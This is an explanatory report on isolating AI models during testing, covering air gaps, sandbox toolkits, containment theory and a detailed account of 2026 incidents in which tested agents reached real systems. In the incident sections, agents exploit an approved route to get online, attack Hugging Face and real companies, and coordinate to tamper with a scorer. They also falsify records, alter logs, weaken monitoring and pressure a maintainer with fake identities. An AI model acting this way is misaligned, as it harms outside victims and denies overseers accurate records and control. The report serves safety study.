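A sandbox is a computing environment that limits software's access to anything outside it. One of several official definitions in *Sandbox*, a glossary page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an environment that keeps suspect software from "any system resources except those for which the software is authorized". How restrictive a sandbox is therefore depends on what its owner authorises, which can include access to the whole internet.

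An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside world, so people have to carry data across by hand, for instance on a memory stick. A common technical definition requires only that the two systems have no physical connection, which would literally allow a wireless one. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) replies to a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly". Some people use the term even more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists "logical" air gaps, in which software separates systems that may share the same cables, so the protection depends on settings.

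Between an open sandbox and an air gap there are networks with restricted routes out, where software can contact only the addresses on an approved list. The table runs from the loosest arrangement to the strictest:

| Arrangement | What it rules out | What people still have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with open internet access | Use of the tester's own files and machines | The sandbox's permissions, and everything the agent does online |
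| Sandbox with approved routes only | Contact with any address not on the list | The list, and the safety of each service on it |
| Sandbox with no network | Any network contact from inside the sandbox | The barrier between the sandbox and its host computer, which may be online |
| Air gap around the whole system | Any network contact at all | What people carry in and out, and whether anyone adds a connection |

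Each step down the table leaves fewer settings to get wrong, but even an air gap depends on people. Deaile points out in *Air Gapping* that an air gap cannot prevent mistakes by insiders. Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked Iranian centrifuges, arrived on a USB drive.

### What isolation protects

Isolation mainly protects anyone outside the test. An agent told to attack a mock company network might attack a real one that it can reach.

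Isolation also protects the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report on the risks of letting outside organisations test closed-weight models before or after release. The report, published by the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, names seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. The risk depends on the tester's level of access. A tester with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers, so the weights can't be stolen from the tester, though someone who stole the tester's password could use the model. A tester with white-box access has the weights and the training data, which allows a more thorough test but makes a break-in far more serious.

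Test answers also need protection. If a model can look them up, a high score shows only that the model can search. Published answers may also end up in the training data of later models, so OpenAI built a new test from recent software flaws before it rated Astra.

Barriers matter more in these tests because testers often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in public versions of a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this in its cybersecurity tests to measure the most a model can do, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. With the filters on, a failed attack might show only that the filter worked. A criminal may also find a way around the filter or use a stolen copy of the model without one. Without filters, only the model's training and the test environment can keep it from reaching the outside world. Testers can't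 rely on the training because it is part of what they are testing, so the environment becomes the main barrier.

### How one toolkit does it

On 7 August 2025, AISI released free sandboxing tools that work with Inspect, its program for testing AI models. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.

Suppose a test requires an agent to find a hidden file on a mock server. The model writes a request to list the server's files. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and passes the result back to the model, which writes its next request. The model itself runs outside the sandbox, so a command that damages the sandbox does not affect the weights or the program that runs the test.

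The toolkit offers three kinds of environment. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with and runs the test in containers, which are separate compartments on one operating system. Kubernetes manages larger and more complex sets of containers. Proxmox creates virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and AISI recommends this stronger separation for high-risk tests.

AISI also classifies isolation along three axes:

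- tooling, which is what the model can use and whether it can run code
- host, which is how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on
- network, which is what the model can contact, including the internet.

A test can restrict an AI system tightly in some ways and loosely in others. A chemistry quiz needs no tools. A programming task needs to run code but may not need a network, while a cybersecurity exercise needs a mock network and a strong barrier around the host.

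Much therefore depends on the person who sets up the test. Inspect's built-in "local" environment runs commands in the same file system as the test itself, and AISI's *Sandboxes* warns testers to use it only when the whole test already runs inside another sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect handles a model's requests in its main process, but that work such as running commands often needs an isolated environment. Anyone who writes a new tool has to make sure that its risky work happens there.

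The design also shows why outside testers seldom use a complete air gap. The sandbox can run without a network, but Inspect has to exchange messages with the model, which usually runs on its developer's computers. To air-gap the whole test, the tester would need its own copy of the model's weights, and a developer worried about theft may refuse to provide one.

AISI has helped its US counterpart and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research adopt the sandboxes. It says its main current concern is accidental damage by agents, but it is also studying how to defend against an agent that attacks Inspect or its own sandbox.

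### Programs that leak

Computer scientists worked on isolation long before anyone needed to test AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program might do its job but also pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer would probably never find out. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem.

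Forbidding a program to call any other program is enough to stop it from leaking information. Lampson rejected this total isolation as "quite impractical", because even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry information. He divided the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, have a proper purpose but could also contain a hidden message. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, other programs can observe how the program affects the computer's speed.

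Lampson thought that the operating system could block covert channels by controlling these side effects, though possibly with high overhead. Accepting some leakage and limiting its amount requires less overhead. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert ones seems to slow the system unreasonably. The practical tradeoff is therefore between how much a system can leak and the overhead of reducing that leakage.

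### The person at the door

A system whose only channel is a text screen still communicates with whoever reads it. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky met people who said they would not release such a system, whatever it told them. He invited them to a game in which he played the AI, the other person played a gatekeeper who could release it, and they talked by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper held out, but both gatekeepers let him out.

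Only the players know how, because the rules forbid them to reveal anything but the result. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy because he thought people who read a transcript would insist that they would have resisted. *shut up and do the impossible* quotes one sceptic who wondered whether the games were faked.

If the reports are honest, even one release refutes the claim that anyone who has firmly decided to refuse can always do so. The games can't show how often persuasion works, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He also played only against people who favoured boxing an AI and couldn't imagine being persuaded. Others have had mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, found the rules inadequate and wrote his own, while a commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* claims never to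 have lost as gatekeeper.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell whether the winning argument depended on the game. A gatekeeper who releases a fictional AI harms nobody, and may do it to make an interesting point. Both gatekeepers had agreed to talk for at least two hours, and the fuller rules that Yudkowsky wrote after the second game also prohibit consulting friends. A real laboratory could require several people to approve any release and let each of them stop listening. It could also give the people who read the system's messages no power to release it.

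### What a container for advanced AI would need

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, turned to the engineering. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of work. They wanted researchers to be able to test such a system safely and also to trust the results, and they listed six things that its container should do:

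- block every unintended way in or out
- keep the system from altering its own logs
- run checks that shut the system down if something is wrong, and that it can neither remove nor examine closely
- make each test exactly repeatable
- restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards
- keep simultaneous tests from communicating with each other.

An air gap helps with the first requirement but does little for the rest. A system with no network connection could still falsify the record of its own test. Babcock and colleagues also warn that staff may add connections to an air-gapped computer to work around a technical problem. They recommend several layers of protection, so that one flaw does not compromise the whole container. They also recommend alarms that let the developers shut the system down before it gets further.

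They class containment as light, medium or heavy by how much it burdens developers. An off button within easy reach is light. Medium containment noticeably slows the system or makes it harder to develop. Restricting a system to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy, because it removes most of the system's usefulness. In 2016 they thought that light measures were enough for the research of the day, but unlikely to be enough for a system that could improve itself. They also identified a circular problem that no container removes, which is that developers must choose the container's strength before the early tests, but need those tests to learn how dangerous the system is and so how strong the container has to be.

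### Whether perfect containment is possible

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that perfect containment is impossible in principle. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. Now suppose that somebody had a perfect harm checker, which always finishes and always tells correctly whether a program will harm people. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and build a new program with two steps:

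1. Run *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world.
2. Do something that harms people.

The new program reaches step 2 only if *T* finishes. If the checker classes the new program as harmful, *T* must finish, and if it classes the program as harmless, *T* must run forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect harm checker can exist and the question is undecidable.

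However, a checker can still block every harmful program if it also blocks some harmless ones. The theorem shows only that no checker can block every harmful program while allowing every harmless one.

For example, a checker might run each program in a sealed simulation for at most a million steps and approve it only if it finishes in that time without doing harm. If *T* is still running at the limit, the checker blocks the new program without having to determine whether *T* would have finished. It also blocks a harmless program that needs two million steps. This conservative rule is safe as long as the simulation is accurate and the checker detects any harm. Both are very hard to achieve for a system that deals with the real world, but the theorem does not rule out either.

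Isolating a program doesn't require predicting what it will do. As Lampson observed, confinement is a constraint imposed on a program while it runs, not a property of the program. A computer with no network hardware can't send an email, whatever software it runs. The proof depends on the program having some harmful operation available, and isolation removes such operations.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence would need information about the whole world and the freedom to act on it to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is a good argument against expecting a system to be both unrestricted and provably safe, but a much weaker objection to isolated testing, because testers can block many harmless actions as long as they can still measure what they need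 to.

### Outputs that people use

A system also affects the world through the people who use its answers. If a model on an air-gapped computer designs a drug, and a chemist copies the formula and makes it, the design has left the machine without crossing a network. Nobody can rule this out without making the system useless, as Bostrom argued. The philosopher David Chalmers likewise concluded that a leakproof system would be impossible or at least pointless, according to *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

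NIST defines a system's *logical perimeter* as a boundary that includes everyone who receives the system's output without a reliable human review, and says that the place of that review is often called an "air gap". By that definition, a drug-designing model is isolated only if a competent person checks the formula before anyone makes the drug.

People can limit a system's output, as Lampson suggested for covert channels. An answer to a question with four options can carry only 2 bits, so ten such answers can convey one of about a million messages, far fewer than a page of text can. But a small output can have a large effect, since a single "yes" might persuade a company to release an unsafe product. Being able to check an answer without trusting the system that gave it often matters more than the size of the output. A simple program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, but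 nobody can check a ten-year business strategy that way.

Testing largely avoids this dilemma because testers usually need only a score and a log of what happened, and nobody has to build or follow what the system proposes. Babcock and colleagues would still handle the logs with great care if the system were far more intelligent than its testers.

### What a sealed test can miss

Isolation can make a test less accurate. An agent in a sealed environment can't download a tool it would easily find online, so it may fail a task it could complete outside. A developer might then wrongly conclude that the model is below a capability tripwire. A sealed test also includes no real strangers for the agent to deceive or protect, so it provides little evidence of how the agent would treat them.

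The model may also notice that its surroundings are artificial, and this evaluation awareness can change the result without the testers realising. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real sessions but recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 1% of their tests (20% of 5%), and running more tests would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

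AISI investigated how much an agent could learn about its surroundings from inside a sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The researchers blocked its access to outside networks, apart from the connection to the language models it needed, and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. The agent:

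- named AISI as the organisation running it
- worked out the full name of an AISI employee
- identified the cloud provider and the hardware
- mapped part of AISI's internal systems
- reconstructed an accurate timeline of some of its research.

The agent also concluded that it was in a test. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept recovering the same information.

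The researchers asked the agent to investigate, so the study shows what an agent can learn but doesn't measure how often agents look without being told to. Testers still can't safely assume that a sandbox hides its owner. Many of AISI's tests let agents use outside services, and an agent could send what it has learned to one of them in a request. Knowing about the test could also help a model sandbag. Removing every clue may not solve the problem, since AISI points out that an empty environment is itself a sign of a test.

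### The debate over connected tests

In August 2026, after models from at least three companies had reached real systems during tests, security specialists began to debate whether test environments should have controlled internet access. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that software companies had isolated their sandboxes for a generation to prevent damage outside them.

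Supporters of connecting test sandboxes to the internet argue that a test should resemble the danger it measures. Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, says testers need to get a model "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". A criminal's agent would have internet access, so a sealed test may underestimate what it could do. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) notes that Irregular has an interest in the outcome, because its own configuration errors had let models reach the internet. That is a reason to examine Lahav's argument closely, but his point about accuracy is sound regardless.

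Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, argues that models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not, and that "the damage is done". This argument is much less persuasive, because past damage doesn't make the next test safe.

The main argument against connected tests is that they put people at risk who never agreed to take part and may not know they were affected. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne says there may be victims nobody knows about. Faster monitoring helps only when the harm takes time to happen. OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. That could interrupt a long attack, but it could not recall a message an agent had already sent to a stranger.

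AISI is tightening its controls after its agents took harmful actions online during a test in July. No sandbox failed, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access for the test. It now requires staff to justify internet access in each case, instead of granting it by default in cybersecurity tests. It is also adding finer controls on what agents can contact, and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

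Testers can get much of the realism without a live connection. The agent in that test had internet access so that it could download tools, but testers can often put the tools, or copies of the websites that offer them, in the sandbox beforehand. Copies go out of date and can't reproduce the responses of real people. For tests that need those responses, testers could recruit volunteers who know they may be dealing with an AI agent, although volunteers who expect an attack are probably harder to deceive than the public.

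## How models reached real systems from test environments in 2026

AI models attacked or contacted real systems from test and training environments several times in 2026. At OpenAI, models twice got past controls that should have kept them offline. The internet connection was open by mistake in tests built by the evaluation company Irregular, while staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had opened theirs on purpose.

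| Incident | What separated the model from the internet | Who noticed first | Time before the model's developer or tester noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests, July | One approved route, to a service that was itself online | Hugging Face | 11 days |
| Irregular's tests, from January | Nothing, by mistake | Anthropic, reviewing old tests | Up to about 7 months |
| AISI's tests, 25 to 28 July | Nothing, on purpose | AISI | Up to 3 days |
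| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Filters with a gap in them | OpenAI | 15 minutes |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They widened their access over the next two days and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate, and it connected its agents to the intrusion the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they no longer worked.

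The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but their sandboxes could contact an internal service that supplied software packages and had an internet connection. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used the service to get online and leave each other messages.

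OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine what the agents did and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

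METR and Redwood analysed the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. Finding solutions to particular tasks was a less common motive, though early reports gave it as the explanation. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote on 29 July that the agents were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets. Within four hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out a general way to obtain flags, but they had read ExploitGym's published description and thought the scorer might reject a flag obtained by cheating.

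The later account is better supported, because it draws on about 1,300 records of what the agents wrote and did. A model's written reasoning can still misrepresent why it acted, so the finding about motive is less certain than the dates. Either way, the agents were trying to pass the test. They also misjudged how it was scored. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

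Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Others were easily persuaded. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to damage real systems, but when another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as permission. The agent either could not tell a peer's message from an operator's order or did not check. Signed commands are meant to remove this weakness.

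The agents also interfered with the evidence. More than 7% of the records contained false results that agents had deliberately produced, though the ones the investigators saw were easy-to-notice trials. Agents also tried to alter records of past actions, but the investigators did not see them succeed in altering the master copy. The investigation covered mainly one week, and it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report.

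### Where the time went

OpenAI had little time to detect and stop the agents before they did irreversible harm. On 8 July the agents regained internet access after OpenAI rebuilt the package service. The next day one of them took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and on 11 July they entered Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had one day to protect the Modal customer and three to protect Hugging Face. Its alert came after 11 days, so stopping the agents immediately would still have been more than a week too late for both. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

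OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. A pause within half an hour of the alert would have protected Hugging Face, though perhaps not the Modal customer. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

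The agents' behaviour had also begun by May. During training on 12 May, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and on 26 May, 46 days before the breach, an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. But the people who led the security response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They were dealing with an outage the agents had caused by overloading the package service. They removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. This accidentally erased the messages but left the agents able to start again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

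In May, OpenAI detected the problem in time but failed to make the right decision about it. Faster alarms would not have fixed that, because someone who saw the alarm also had to know that it mattered and be able to stop the run.

### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI's next disclosed case was much smaller. An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent tried several other ways to get an answer. OpenAI's controls blocked most of them, but the agent found a gap that let it exchange short messages with a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent first asked a test question and was told that Paris is the capital of France. It then sent 18 more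 questions, 14 containing clues and four asking for further ways to reach the web.

OpenAI's monitoring quickly produced an alert, but the run did not stop automatically, though the company had expected it to. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was severe enough for OpenAI's 30-minute rule to apply, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

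The agent does not seem to have harmed anyone, but OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and although monitoring detected this, detection did little good without a working way to stop the agent. The agent behaved this way even though OpenAI's training had correctly penalised it.

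### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run dated from April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

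All these tests ran in environments built by Irregular. Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a flag. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. It broke in and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The library's security system removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped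 when it identified the target as real.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, arguing that the models had believed the information in the prompt and that the newest one had stopped by itself. It changed its view in September, concluding in a longer assessment that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly.

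The evidence for this revision comes mostly from rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents. When researchers changed the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that harm was more likely but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July, but the model continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

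In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026 during another of Irregular's tests. The July review had missed a set of records that included this run. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from tests and training and found no other case as serious.

OpenAI's models had also used Irregular's faulty environment. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target and used credentials it found there. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents with other developers' models. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face had prompted Anthropic's review, which led to the discovery of this second incident involving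 OpenAI's models.

### Tests with deliberate internet access

AISI ran 122 tests on seven models in which agents attacked a simulated network while connected to the live internet. In ten of the tests, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that AISI had not authorised. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

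Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The difference is large, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages. GPT-5.6 Sol used a key that another developer's agent had left exposed. AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, but they could still interact through the open internet.

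The activity began on 25 July and went undetected for up to three days. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm, but it credits this largely to careful people outside the institute and says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

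### Whether the models escaped

Newspapers called most of these incidents escapes. The word fits best when a model defeats a working barrier, as OpenAI's agents did in July. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) overstated the strength of that barrier by describing a "highly isolated environment", although the sandboxes shared a service with internet access.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the Claude models "broke out" of their test environment. Anthropic says that they used an open path, which is more accurate because there was no barrier to break. The open path does not excuse what the models did next. AISI also rejects the term "broke out" for its own case, because its agents used a connection it had given them and did not try to leave the sandbox.

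In the September case, the agent found a way around a working barrier but got only short messages through. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) states that the "kill switch failed". The automatic trigger, or tripwire, failed, but the manual stop worked once somebody used it.

"Escape" can also suggest that a model copied itself elsewhere and runs beyond its developer's control. Anthropic found no case in which Claude tried this. In the published accounts of the OpenAI and AISI incidents, the agents acted on remote systems, but the models still ran on computers that their developers could turn off. The incidents therefore ended when someone stopped the runs.

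### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI shut down the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, encrypted its weights and restricted access to them. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen and test the security of its research systems. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's September account of GPT-6 Astra.

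It also extended its monitoring. A monitor must now read the model's reasoning during any training or test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that the system can take 30 minutes to send an alert, and that staff then have another 30 minutes to dismiss it. Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and a pause.

After the September incident OpenAI went further and paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Before restarting, it required proof that it had closed the gap and more attempts by its own testers to find others. It will not resume training the model involved. It has also added blocking controls at two independent layers, in addition to the 35-second control for halting research models. OpenAI admitted in October that agents had weakened its monitoring, which is a serious problem for the August repairs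 because they depend heavily on monitoring.

Anthropic's pauses lasted about as long. By the end of August, it had resumed its own cybersecurity tests and those run by outside partners, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of that training had restarted by 31 August, but some environments still needed human review and others needed a better monitor.

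A new program now watches Anthropic's tests and blocks any action that looks like an attempt to leave the test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. Organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards have to follow new rules as well. They should:

- keep the environment offline by default and verify this before every test
- have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, without internet access and under close supervision
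- make sure that the task has a solution
- state which systems the model may attack
- monitor the run as it happens and end it if the model goes beyond those limits.

Anthropic will consider exceptions for tests that need the internet. AISI made a similar change. OpenAI made a more limited one, promising on 4 August to review how it agrees on scope, isolation and stopping conditions with outside testers.

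### Failures that recur

Anthropic admits that it had relied mostly on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. This is risky because developers run so many tests. A barrier that fails in one run in 10,000 would fail about 14 times in 141,006 runs. If a second barrier were equally reliable and failed independently, the chance of both failing in the same run even once would be about 1 in 700. Real barriers are seldom so independent. In Irregular's tests, for example, the prompt and the monitoring were both based on the belief that the machines were offline, so one mistake undermined both.

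Nobody had tested that belief. A quick attempt to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox would probably have revealed the mistake before the first run. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July attack, but its tests missed the flaws that the agents later found. Checking a configuration is therefore a good way to catch an outside connection left open, but it is less effective against unknown flaws.

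The false statement in the prompt made matters worse, because a model that believes it has no internet access may conclude that any website it reaches is part of the simulation. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. This is sensible but unlikely to be enough, because Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it knew was real, and AISI's agents misused an internet connection that they had not been told they lacked.

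Most of the incidents also began with a task that the agent could not complete as intended. The ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The fictional targets in Irregular's tests were sometimes unreachable. At AISI, an error in the prompt led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but others misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

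Training probably contributes too. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face case. This version attacked the simulated platform in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did.

Outsiders often noticed or stopped the harm before the organisation responsible did. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents, the software library removed Claude's package, and a volunteer maintainer rejected the code from AISI's test. Developers can't count on this, because other victims noticed nothing. They also can't assume that a monitor would have helped. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers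 removed the model's reasoning, leaving only its instructions and actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Why these cases don't test an air gap

No model in these incidents had to cross an air gap. OpenAI's July sandboxes had an approved route to a service with internet access, its September environment shared a system for looking up internet addresses with the outside world, and the other tests had a live connection. The incidents therefore provide no evidence about whether a model can get out of a system with no network at all.

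The incidents offer some support for isolation. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, which is plausible because the models attacked targets they found on the internet. When Anthropic checked recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found errors in how staff had configured them. Models had exploited some of these errors, but none had broken through the barrier to an outside system.

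An air gap would have removed the routes these agents used. It would not have corrected a prompt that misled the model or a task with no solution, and agents that shared an internal service could still have used it to exchange messages. Anyone who saw an agent testing the barrier would also still have had to tell a person who could stop the run, and OpenAI's May warnings exposed that step as a weakness.

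## What can be undone and what cannot

Stopping an AI system prevents further harm, but the harm it has already done has to be repaired separately, and sometimes can't be. In the 2026 incidents, ending the runs stopped the agents but didn't bring back the private data they had taken from Hugging Face or clean up the 15 systems that had already run Claude's package.

### Degrees and levels of reversibility

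Automated planning is a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. *POLAR* (2026) summarises how researchers in the field define reversibility. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that existed before it. This definition gives a yes or no answer and ignores how long the sequence takes and what it costs.

Someone who has to clean up after an agent needs to know which state can be restored, how fully, how soon, and what will be spent or lost in the process. Restoring last night's supplier records takes a few minutes and brings back every bank detail, but it loses the corrections that staff made this morning. Recovering a payment may take weeks of letters and bring back half the money.

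Whether something can be undone also depends on whether it is an agent's action, a change to the version of the model behind the agent, or a change that an AI system makes in society. The company can restore a record in minutes, and a model's developer may be able to return to last month's version within a day. But if the company dismissed its accounts clerks when it started using the agent, neither step brings back the people who knew how to do the work by hand.

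### Restoring, holding back and compensating

A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved copy of a system's state that people can restore later. For the coding agents measured in *RippleCP* (2026), saving a checkpoint took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring one took 9.7 seconds. These delays are small for an agent that works for an hour.

A snapshot restores only what it copied. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that LangGraph and LangChain, two toolkits for building agents, save the agent's own progress, so going back doesn't undo the commands the agent has run. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), people can always cut the text an agent works from back to an earlier point, but they can restore the outside world only in part. A snapshot can also preserve a mistake. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a technically sound snapshot that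 contains a document that had already failed its checks.

Restoring a snapshot can cause new harm. Suppose the office agent saves a snapshot at 10:00, pays an invoice at 10:05 and crashes at 10:06. Staff restore the 10:00 snapshot, which has no record of the payment, so the agent pays the invoice again. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), several 2026 works show that restored agents can repeat actions unless the system records which ones have already taken effect. One remedy is to give each payment a unique number, so that the bank ignores any request with a repeated number.

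A database transaction makes either all of its changes or none of them, and the changes become permanent only when the transaction commits at the end. Cancelling it before then is easy. However, the database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, so a task that lasts for hours keeps anyone else who needs them waiting.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a way to avoid these long locks. A saga divides a long task into steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which commits at once. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating action *C*ᵢ that undoes its effect. If the task has to stop after step *j*, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

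*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Compensating for a step is different from restoring the old state. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and a saga adds one, making 41. Another customer then books, making 42. If the saga has to cancel, its compensating action subtracts one and leaves 41. Restoring the old figure of 40 would drop the other customer's reservation from the count.

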